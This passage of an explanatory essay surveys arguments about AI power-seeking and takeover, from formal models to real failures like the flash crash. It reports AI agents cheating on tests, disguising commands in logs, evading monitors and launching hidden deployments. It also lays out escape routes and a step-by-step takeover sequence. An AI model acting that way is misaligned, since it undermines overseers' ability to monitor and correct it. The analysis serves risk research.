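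Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling of rewards. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but that doesn't mean they came close to becoming one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent whose training was imperfect but reasonable. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might still be hard to find one that didn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

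To argue that modern systems don't take goals so literally, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could recognise the right thing to say, which is progress over a system that can only count points. But Carlsmith's banana-seeking agent could have given the same answer, so this refusal is weak evidence about what a model would do.

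Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more modest version of the thesis. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree and says that one position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and might accept some risk to reach it.

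Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no answer to which of two positions is more powerful. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can boost one outcome |
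|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each agent wants a different kind of power, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. The exception is nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have little to gain elsewhere. His result therefore matters most if some system has a good chance of gaining that much control. We can infer relatively little from it about agents in a crowded world, where nobody can dominate and trying to do so is risky. Networked agents that have to deal with banks, cloud providers and each other are in a situation more like this, at least for now.

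### The recommender that changes its readers

Turner and colleagues start with unknown goals. Everitt and colleagues start with a particular design and ask what it gives the system a reason to influence. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which boxes for the system's decision, its reward (or utility) and other variables are joined by arrows from causes to effects. For their system that picks posts to win clicks, part of the diagram looks like this:

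choice of posts → reader's later opinions → clicks

The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if controlling that variable is a way to get reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when the variable lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the reward. The reader's opinions lie on such a path, so the system may have a reason to change them. Whether it has one depends on the numerical relationships that the arrows represent.

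Suppose the recommender shows a reader one post today and one tomorrow. Today, the reader would click on a calm post with probability 0.5 and a provocative one with probability 0.4. But a provocative post today would change the reader's opinions and raise the probability of a click on another one tomorrow to 0.8.

Calm today, calm tomorrow: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks
Provocative today, provocative tomorrow: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 expected clicks

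The recommender does better by starting with the post that the reader likes less. If the provocative post had left the reader's opinions unchanged, the recommender's best expected total would have been 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the extra 0.3 comes entirely from changing those opinions.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) stresses that to manipulate users' opinions, an agent needs both the ability to change them and a motive, meaning that the change raises its expected reward. Such behaviour can emerge from training. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which a learning algorithm polarised users with its early recommendations and then did better by catering to their new views. The experiment shows that an algorithm can find this strategy, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how easily real people's opinions would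 change.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the example, a provocative post today would be worth at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the recommender would choose the calm one. It would still have a reason to find posts that suit the reader, but not to change the reader's opinions.

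*Discovering Agents* (2022) challenges this conclusion by asking whether the recommender would behave differently if people responded to posts differently. Under one plausible reading of the redesign, it would, which suggests that it might still be steering opinions. This is possible because the rules behind a diagram can depend on one another. For example, if a company trained its click predictor on readers whose opinions had already shifted, the predictor might favour provocative posts after all. According to *Discovering Agents*, an analysis of the diagram is reliable only when the rules for the agent's decisions are the only ones that depend on other rules.

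This kind of model is more useful to an engineer than a count of all possible goals, because it shows which arrow to remove. But it includes only the arrows that people draw. The recommender's possible effects fit on a page, while an agent with email, a web browser and a bank key could affect its reward in ways that its designers never thought to include.

### When a robot would leave its off switch alone

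Most of the goals in Turner's count favour avoiding shutdown, but designers might be able to pick one that doesn't. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a robot whose goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, though it is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out a planned action in a way that the person can't stop, turn itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

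Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Turning itself off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better to defer because the person's decision gives it useful information, so it doesn't need a rule telling it to obey. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the role of uncertainty explicit by adding an opening move in which chance sets the value of the action. The person learns this value, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

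People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring is still worth 5. At an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting, and at higher rates the robot does better to ignore the person. In general, if e is the person's error rate and p is the robot's probability that the action is good, deferring is better than acting when e < 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

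That condition gets harder to meet as the robot learns. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan will defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot is right 95% of the time, but its incentive depends on what it believes. A robot that is confident but wrong has as much reason to bypass its off switch as an equally confident robot that is right, and people need the switch most when the robot is wrong. The game also leaves out persuasion. A robot that could talk to the person before they decide, and thought their judgement was poor, might have a reason to mislead them.

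The off-switch game's biggest assumption is that the robot already cares about what the person wants. The chess robot would learn nothing about how to play more chess from its owner's wish to switch it off, so uncertainty about the owner's wishes would give it no reason to wait. The game shows that accepting shutdown can be consistent with pursuing a goal, but not how to train a system to have that goal.

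### Striking first

In the off-switch game, the person is on the robot's side. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) instead considers what might happen when people and AI systems each have reason to fear the other. It argues that under present law the two sides would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's dominant strategy (the one that does best whatever the other side does) is to permanently disempower or destroy the other.

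The following payoffs are illustrative, but they have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to the AI.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by holding back. This can happen even if neither side hates the other, and a promise of peace won't help if there is no penalty for breaking it.

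Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which are private-law rights that corporations already have. At present an AI cannot legally hold people to a bargain. If it could, both sides could trade, and a war would end that trade. Suppose trade adds an amount g to each side's payoff if both keep the peace. Peace is then worth 3 + g to each side, which is more than the payoff of 4 from a surprise attack if g is greater than 1.

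Contracts don't make peace certain even then, because a side that expects an attack still does better to fight. If p is the probability that the other side will keep the peace, then:

Keeping the peace: p × (3 + g)
Attacking: p × 4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 3p + 1

Keeping the peace is better when p, each side's confidence in the other, is greater than 1/g, where g is the value of trade. Each side needs to be more than 50% confident if trade is worth 2, but only more than 10% confident if it is worth 10. The proposal therefore works best when trade is very valuable and both sides know it.

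One objection is that people may have little to offer. An AI that could do everything for itself might gain less than 1 from trade, which would again make attacking its dominant strategy. This could happen just as AI systems became powerful enough to win. Enforcement is also a problem, because a court can make a company pay for a broken contract but can't punish a side that has permanently disempowered the other. In this version of the game, the loss of future trade deters an attack, and legal penalties matter only for smaller disputes.

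Property rights could also make an AI more dangerous. Suppose its wealth raised its payoff from a surprise attack from 4 to 6. With trade worth 4, the AI would then have to be more than 50% confident that humans would remain peaceful, up from 25%, for peace to be its better choice. Rights reduce the risk only if they add more to the value of peace than to the value of winning.

The starting payoffs are also open to dispute. They assume the AI's goals conflict with people's and that either side could win by striking first. The agents METR assessed in early 2026 could plausibly have started only small rogue deployments, so a surprise attack would probably have gained them little. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that discusses the model, says there is almost no other formal game theory about humans and advanced AI, so there are few alternative payoffs to compare with the model's.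 The model also treats all AI systems as one player and all people as another. In a network of many agents with different owners and goals, some might trade with people while others attacked, and agents that kept their contracts could help stop those that broke them.

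## How networked agents might take control

Salib and Goldstein's game assumes that AI systems could defeat humanity by striking first, but it doesn't specify how. Researchers have proposed two main routes. In one, agents escape onto the internet and run on computers where nobody can switch them off. In the other, they stay inside the company that built them and gain influence over the models that replace them. Each route requires a series of events and fails if any of them doesn't happen.

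### Escape onto the internet

Anthony Aguirre described to Gulf News how an escape might begin. An agent that will bend rules to finish its task contacts a company that rents out computing power and arranges to run there. Either the agent pays, or somebody else pays without knowing what is running on their machines. The agent then spreads by hacking into more hardware or by getting money, perhaps in Bitcoin.

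For this to end in a takeover, the agents would have to:

1. get a capable model running outside its developer's control;
2. find enough computing power and money to keep it running;
3. spread faster than people can remove them;
4. gain a hold over services that people can't do without;
5. use that hold to stop people from regaining control.

The July attack on Hugging Face came close to the first item on this list but did not reach it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel quotes Hugging Face's account of a fleet of programs that ran on 11 machines and restarted itself when anyone deleted parts of it. But those machines only carried out commands from a model still running at OpenAI, and the attack ended when something there stopped the agents.

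An agent could cut that tie by copying its model's weights to outside machines. It could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Patel's guest Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack, suggested that agents unable to copy themselves might start open models elsewhere, with instructions to help them. John Thickstun's point that the leading models need massive data centres is a good objection to the first method but a weaker one to the second, since many open models are smaller. He told Gulf News that he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a leading model could replicate itself on other systems. If people then shut it down in one place, it might reappear in Russia.

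Running costs are another obstacle. A botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers controlled by an attacker, costs its owner very little because the victims supply the machines and electricity. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) that an AI swarm also needs models and a lot of computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off. An open model removes that check, but the computing still costs money. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint would be weaker if the agents could also steal computing power.

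Whether escaped agents persist depends on a race between copying and removal. Suppose the number of copies grows by a fraction g each month, and defenders then remove a fraction d of them:

Copies next month = copies now × (1 + g) × (1 − d)

If the copies double each month (g = 1), defenders have to remove more than half of them every month to make the number fall. If the copies grow by only 10% a month, removing a little over 9% is enough. Defenders don't have to find every copy at once, but if they stop early, the survivors can multiply again. Patel compared controlling widespread rogue agents to getting rid of the mosquitoes in Florida.

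### The botnet warning

Amodei (2026) gave the best-known warning about this route in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower AI development. The July attack did little economic damage, but he argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. He worried that a swarm like this might be able to seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet that defenders couldn't remove, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

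He wrote in September 2026, so the period runs from March to September 2027. He claimed that a swarm might be able to do this by then, but he did not predict that one would.

A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would still be less than the trillion that Carlsmith required for his fourth premise, and he thought that people might recover even from a trillion-dollar loss. Amodei expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. A threat to civilisation would therefore have to come from later, stronger AI rather than from the botnet Amodei described.

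The security specialists whom Sabin interviewed were divided. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because it runs across so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea far-fetched and complained that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could become real. Amodei's essay is open to that complaint, because it gives few details of how the botnet would form or survive. Sabin adds that the July agents were taking a hacking test and that their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, were switched off.

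Other specialists thought that a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. A 2024 accident supports his point about suppliers. Gulf News recalls that a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. In November 2026, faults at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator led to speculation about a superintelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, and there was no evidence of malicious AI.

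An experimental program has spread out of control before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* describes the Morris worm, a Cornell student's experiment that in 1988 infected about 10% of the machines on the internet. The incident led industry and government to prepare for deliberate attacks. The worm is only a partial precedent because it couldn't find new ways into machines after administrators closed the old ones, whereas a capable agent might.

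### From damage to control

Suppose a swarm infected the computers of several banks and a power company, and threatened to shut them down. The owners could give in, or disconnect the machines and restore them from backups. The threat would work only while the swarm could do damage faster than people could repair it. Cutting off the electricity might also shut down some of the machines the swarm was running on.

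Aguirre told Gulf News that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital. He found it easier to imagine criminals seeking a ransom, or hostile states, using AI to attack critical infrastructure. An agent that only wanted computing power would usually do better to avoid detection and leave the hospital working.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) criticises the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. The essay argues for naming the specific harms such an agent could do and building a defence against each. It treats cyberattacks as urgent because agents can carry them out without human help, and it recommends separate defences against biological and military risks. This is a fair challenge to the idea that agents could take control through the internet. Agents have broken into outside servers and could plausibly go on to build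 a damaging botnet, but nobody has explained in detail how a botnet would lead to lasting control over people.

### Staying inside the company

Cotra worries more about agents that stay inside an AI company than about agents that leave. The company has a huge pool of computing power, and an agent that got hold of an employee's credentials might be able to use some of it. The company also produces the next generation of models, so a small group of hidden agents could grow more powerful as the company's technology improved.

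On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she explained why agents might start a rogue deployment. Each of the July agents had a task, often an impossible one, and a limited budget for it. They were already collecting general-purpose resources to help them cheat. If one of them had found an easy way to launch more agents, she thinks it would probably have told the others. The new agents could have run unmonitored and worked only on finding ways to help the original agents cheat. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training, which rewards models for convincing people that a problem is solved.

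Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, sketched how such a deployment could grow into a takeover:

| Step | Evidence so far | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start a hidden deployment on the company's computers | METR judged small ones plausible in early 2026 | Strict limits on what can launch an agent |
| They disable or fool the systems that should detect it | Some July agents disguised commands in their own logs | Monitors that agents can't reach |
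| They bring newer models into the group | Later agents, running on a different model, found the July swarm's message board and built on its work | Checks on training data and on what new models can read |
| The company hands them most of its work, including AI development | Companies already delegate a growing share of AI research | People keep control of training and security |
| Governments and armies come to depend on the compromised models | Forecast | Several independent suppliers |
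| The agents seize physical power | Conjecture | Weapons and infrastructure that people can run without AI |

The evidence for the early steps is fragmentary. Nobody has publicly documented a hidden deployment that survived, fooled its monitors and recruited a newer model. The later steps, which start once governments depend on compromised models, are a forecast about institutions as much as about AI.

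Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the July attack felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She was describing the change in agents' behaviour, not the probability of a takeover. She also expected frontier agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. That estimate covers only the first row of the table. Two days later, after readers asked questions, she edited the post to spell out the rest of the sequence, which she called plausible but did not date. In the interview, she acknowledged that dramatically better security at companies could delay even the first step.

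This sequence does not fully explain the agents' motive. Agents that formed a group to pass a test have no obvious use for an army, and the test will end. Cotra argues that a hidden deployment would keep changing. As its agents exchanged messages and instructions, its purpose could shift from helping with the test to keeping itself going and making itself smarter. The purpose of a human organisation can shift in a similar way, but there is little evidence about whether this would happen in a group of agents.

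### Would anyone notice?

The July agents were bad at hiding from people. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they barely thought about humans, and that once some of them gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's computers, they acted so conspicuously that the security team quickly shut them down. She doubts this clumsiness will last. The agents had read a paper that led them to expect an automatic scorer, and they put great effort into fooling it. She thinks they would probably have tried just as hard to fool human reviewers if the paper had described them instead. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this, because the company has withdrawn the main model involved.

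AI as Normal Technology draws a more hopeful lesson from the same facts. Rogue behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. If abilities improve gradually, there should be more warnings before a disaster. Cotra fears that the next swarm will hide better, so the July attack could be the last clear warning. The disagreement is partly about whether agents will learn to hide before companies can monitor them properly, and the July attack alone isn't enough evidence to settle it.

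A busy company may also overlook evidence it already has. Cotra's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the agents' transcripts, and she admitted that they would have had little protection if it had lied or withheld information. AI models make so many ordinary mistakes that investigators could easily dismiss a suspicious omission as another one.

### AI needs people

One practical objection to takeover scenarios is that computers depend on people for electricity, replacement chips and repairs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everybody in a society like today's would probably doom itself.

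The RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on national security, reached a related conclusion about extinction. As The Sociable summarises its report, an AI would need four things to be a true extinction threat:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- access to key systems that control physical equipment;
- the ability to survive without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people.

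A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe. Even a pandemic would not be enough, because the AI would still have to reach isolated groups of survivors.

An AI's need for engineers is a strong argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against takeover. The AI would have a reason to keep the engineers alive, but also a reason to keep them working for it. It could pay them through ordinary companies without their knowing who had placed the orders. Rulers have long depended on farmers and soldiers without giving them control. People could strike or sabotage the machines, but they would first have to realise what was happening and agree on what to do.

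An agent's reason to protect people also depends on its goal. An agent needs chip factories if it wants to play chess for a century, but not if it wants to finish a task by Friday. Some of the July agents ended their own runs early to help the rest of the group, so at least those agents were not prioritizing their own continued operation.

In time, AI may depend less on people. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that countries will eventually have to use AI strategists, drones, and robots that can manufacture and build around the clock to stay competitive. Patel was much less sure of the timing and thought widespread robotics might not arrive until the later 2030s or the 2040s. To replace people completely, the robots would have to mine materials, run power stations, make advanced chips and repair each other. Until then, an AI that planned far ahead would have a reason to wait, much as Bostrom's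 paperclip maker might cooperate for years before turning on people.

People are becoming more dependent on AI. A company that uses agents for a few reports can switch them off with little disruption. If agents ran its payroll, security and supply chain, stopping them could bankrupt it. Its managers could still physically cut the power, but they might hesitate unless they were very sure it was necessary.

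### Defenders have AI too

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. They can find and fix flaws before attackers reach them, and watch networks continuously. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, an interview with the security researcher Joshua Saxe, discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders and why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s never came.

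Good security tools protect only the organisations that use them. A company like Google can strengthen its defences quickly, but according to Gulf News, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch software and build defences. AI as Normal Technology says it is uncertain whether better agents will help attackers or defenders more. The essay also says that known methods of control would have prevented the July attack, and acknowledges that its authors had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

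Defensive AI is more useful against a takeover through the internet than against one through a company. Defenders on the internet can choose among models from several developers, and most of their machines would be free of the attackers. Inside a compromised company, the model checking the logs may be a copy of the one causing the trouble. Patel suggested that independently trained open models might be more willing to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubted that they could restrain the leading systems, because she expects open models to be much less capable.

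### Every step has to succeed

Long chains of events look unlikely when each step is uncertain. Cotra's sequence has six steps, so if each had a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1.6%:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016

At 80% for each step, the chance would be about 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. Agents skilled enough to fool a company's monitors would probably also be better than average at influencing its next model, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The same skill would help much less in getting a government to hand over its weapons.

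There could also be many attempts. If each had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed with a probability of about 63%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because people can learn from the ones they catch. After the July attack, OpenAI withdrew the model, and outside investigators published what the agents had done. A company can't learn this way from an attempt it never detects, but any agents that survived the attempt could leave notes for the next group.

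## How narrow systems could add up to catastrophe

Many narrow AI systems, each doing roughly the job its owner bought it for, could together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. That harm could build up until people were unable to undo it. Unlike the takeover scenarios, this path to catastrophe doesn't require any single system to be dangerous or any agents to gain and keep control. We can examine past experience for evidence, because narrow systems have been setting prices, trading shares and guarding computers for years.

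### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Competing sellers normally undercut one another. Sellers collude when they cooperate to keep prices high, and an explicit agreement to do so is usually illegal. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude by themselves.

In the main experiment, two programs competed in a simulated market. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices. A program remembered only the last pair of prices, so it could find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each situation and each price it might charge next, it kept an estimate of its long-run profit, which made 3,375 estimates in all. After every period it updated one of them:

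New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount rate δ, here 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs started by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate. They could not send each other messages, and nobody had programmed them to collude.

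Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured the results on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (the profit the two firms would make if they acted as a single monopoly):

Profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

To test whether the high prices only meant that the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts lost money overall for the program that made them. The programs also charged nearly competitive prices when they had no memory or gave little weight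 to future profits, and retaliation can't deter price cuts in either case. This is good evidence that they had learned to collude rather than learned badly. Each had an incentive to keep its price high because its rival would respond to a cut with one of its own.

The market was artificial, though, and the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle into stable behavior. Few companies would let a program experiment at their expense for that long, although prices began to rise much earlier.

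### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that used it. In a shorter article with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain how they identified the users. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

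Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of support from head office. This works only if that support affected a station's margins through the software alone.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, to almost 40% above those in markets where none did. In those markets, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This fits the pattern in the simulations, but Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also could not tell whether neighbouring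 stations used the same software, which might have coordinated prices for all its customers.

The harm to each driver was small. If a station had been making 10 cents on a litre, a 40% increase in that margin would have cost the driver another 4 cents a litre. But competition law in most countries would not forbid what the companies did, because each had bought software without agreeing anything with a rival.

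### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied trading in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Their paper quotes the regulators' account of the afternoon (times are for New York):

- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned.
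- 2:32 to 2:45: The program sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very rapidly, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought the contracts and sold shares, which spread the pressure to the stock market.
- 2:45:28: Buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
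- 2:45:33: Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover. Some individual shares and funds kept falling because sell orders could find few buyers.
- 3:08: Most prices were back to normal. Since 2:40, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from where they had started.

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would have been 900, and if trading had doubled, 1,800. But heavy trading did not mean there were many willing buyers. The regulators thought the market had arguably not yet absorbed the program's earlier orders, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders were selling too, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.

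According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, the S&P 500 fell as low as 8.6% below the previous day's close. No program had to malfunction to cause this fall. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. They and the other short-term traders who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers never held a combined net position of more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

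The five-second pause worked, but it covered only one market. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a wider safeguard that the SEC approved in June. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for the next five minutes.

### One faulty file

The flash crash spread because programs reacted to one another. Systems can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier, as happened in the accident at the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024.

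CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it new rules for detecting attacks. One type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's tests missed the mismatch because they had always set the last field to accept anything, so the software never tried to read a 21st value. The rules sent out on 19 July did require one, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

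The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but this didn't help machines that had already installed it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices crashed, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines but included many at hospitals and airlines. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the affected software back online. CrowdStrike had sent the file to customers without a staged rollout, in which a few machines get an update first. It has since introduced staged rollouts.

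The accident is evidence about shared dependence, not about how AI behaves, because the faulty rules were not AI. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different security product, and each product has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one hospital is down each day, and the other 99 can take its patients. If all 100 use the same product, the average is the same, but on one day in a hundred every hospital goes down at once. Most commercial AI agents rely on one of three model families, so a fault in one family could have a similar effect.

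Failures that occur close together aren't necessarily connected. The outages of November 2026 came within days of each other, but IBTimes UK reported a separate cause for each. Such clusters can happen by chance. If unrelated major outages occur once every four weeks on average, the chance of three or more in any particular week is only about 0.2%, but the chance of at least one such week in ten years is about two in three. A cluster alone is therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

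### How local harm could spread and last

None of these failures came anywhere near a catastrophe. Several theories try to explain how failures of this kind could grow into one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. The paper demonstrates a coordination failure with two language models that had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle, one trained to pull over to the right and the other to the left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, although either rule would have worked if both models had followed it.

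In this account, catastrophe would come mainly from errors that compound as agents react to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by repeatedly responding to each other's prices. Nobody was hurt, but agents that run power grids could get into similar loops. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to be better at coordinating when they share a goal. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing their own side's interests.

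Compounding errors explain how harm spreads, but not why it would last. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) separates sudden harm, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run grid, from slow harm, such as the political polarisation that recommendation algorithms may encourage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, that gradually weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

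The mechanism in Kasirzadeh's account is the loss of the ability to recover. A simple way to picture it is:

Capacity to recover next year = capacity now − damage + repair

A society can have accidents indefinitely without getting weaker if repair keeps up with damage, but if repairs fall slightly short every year, it may seem fine until a bad year comes.

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe how competition could leave people unable to stop a harmful system. In their story of a "production web", companies use AI to automate management and then almost every other job. Automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with each other, so companies that keep human staff fall behind. Eventually, companies in mining, construction, energy, transport and manufacturing can supply one another without any human work. For a long time, people benefit from cheap goods. The companies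 then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, but people depend on them too much to shut them down and can't agree on when to try.

The companies in the story pursue profit and market share, as their human managers did, without aiming to harm anyone. But they no longer need healthy workers or customers. *TASRA* compares humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees.

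*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader version of this argument. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI could fill all these roles, people could still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions would have less reason to respond to them. Losses in one area could then cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer depended on people could lobby for laws that suited them but further weakened people's economic position.

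### Why past failures stayed small

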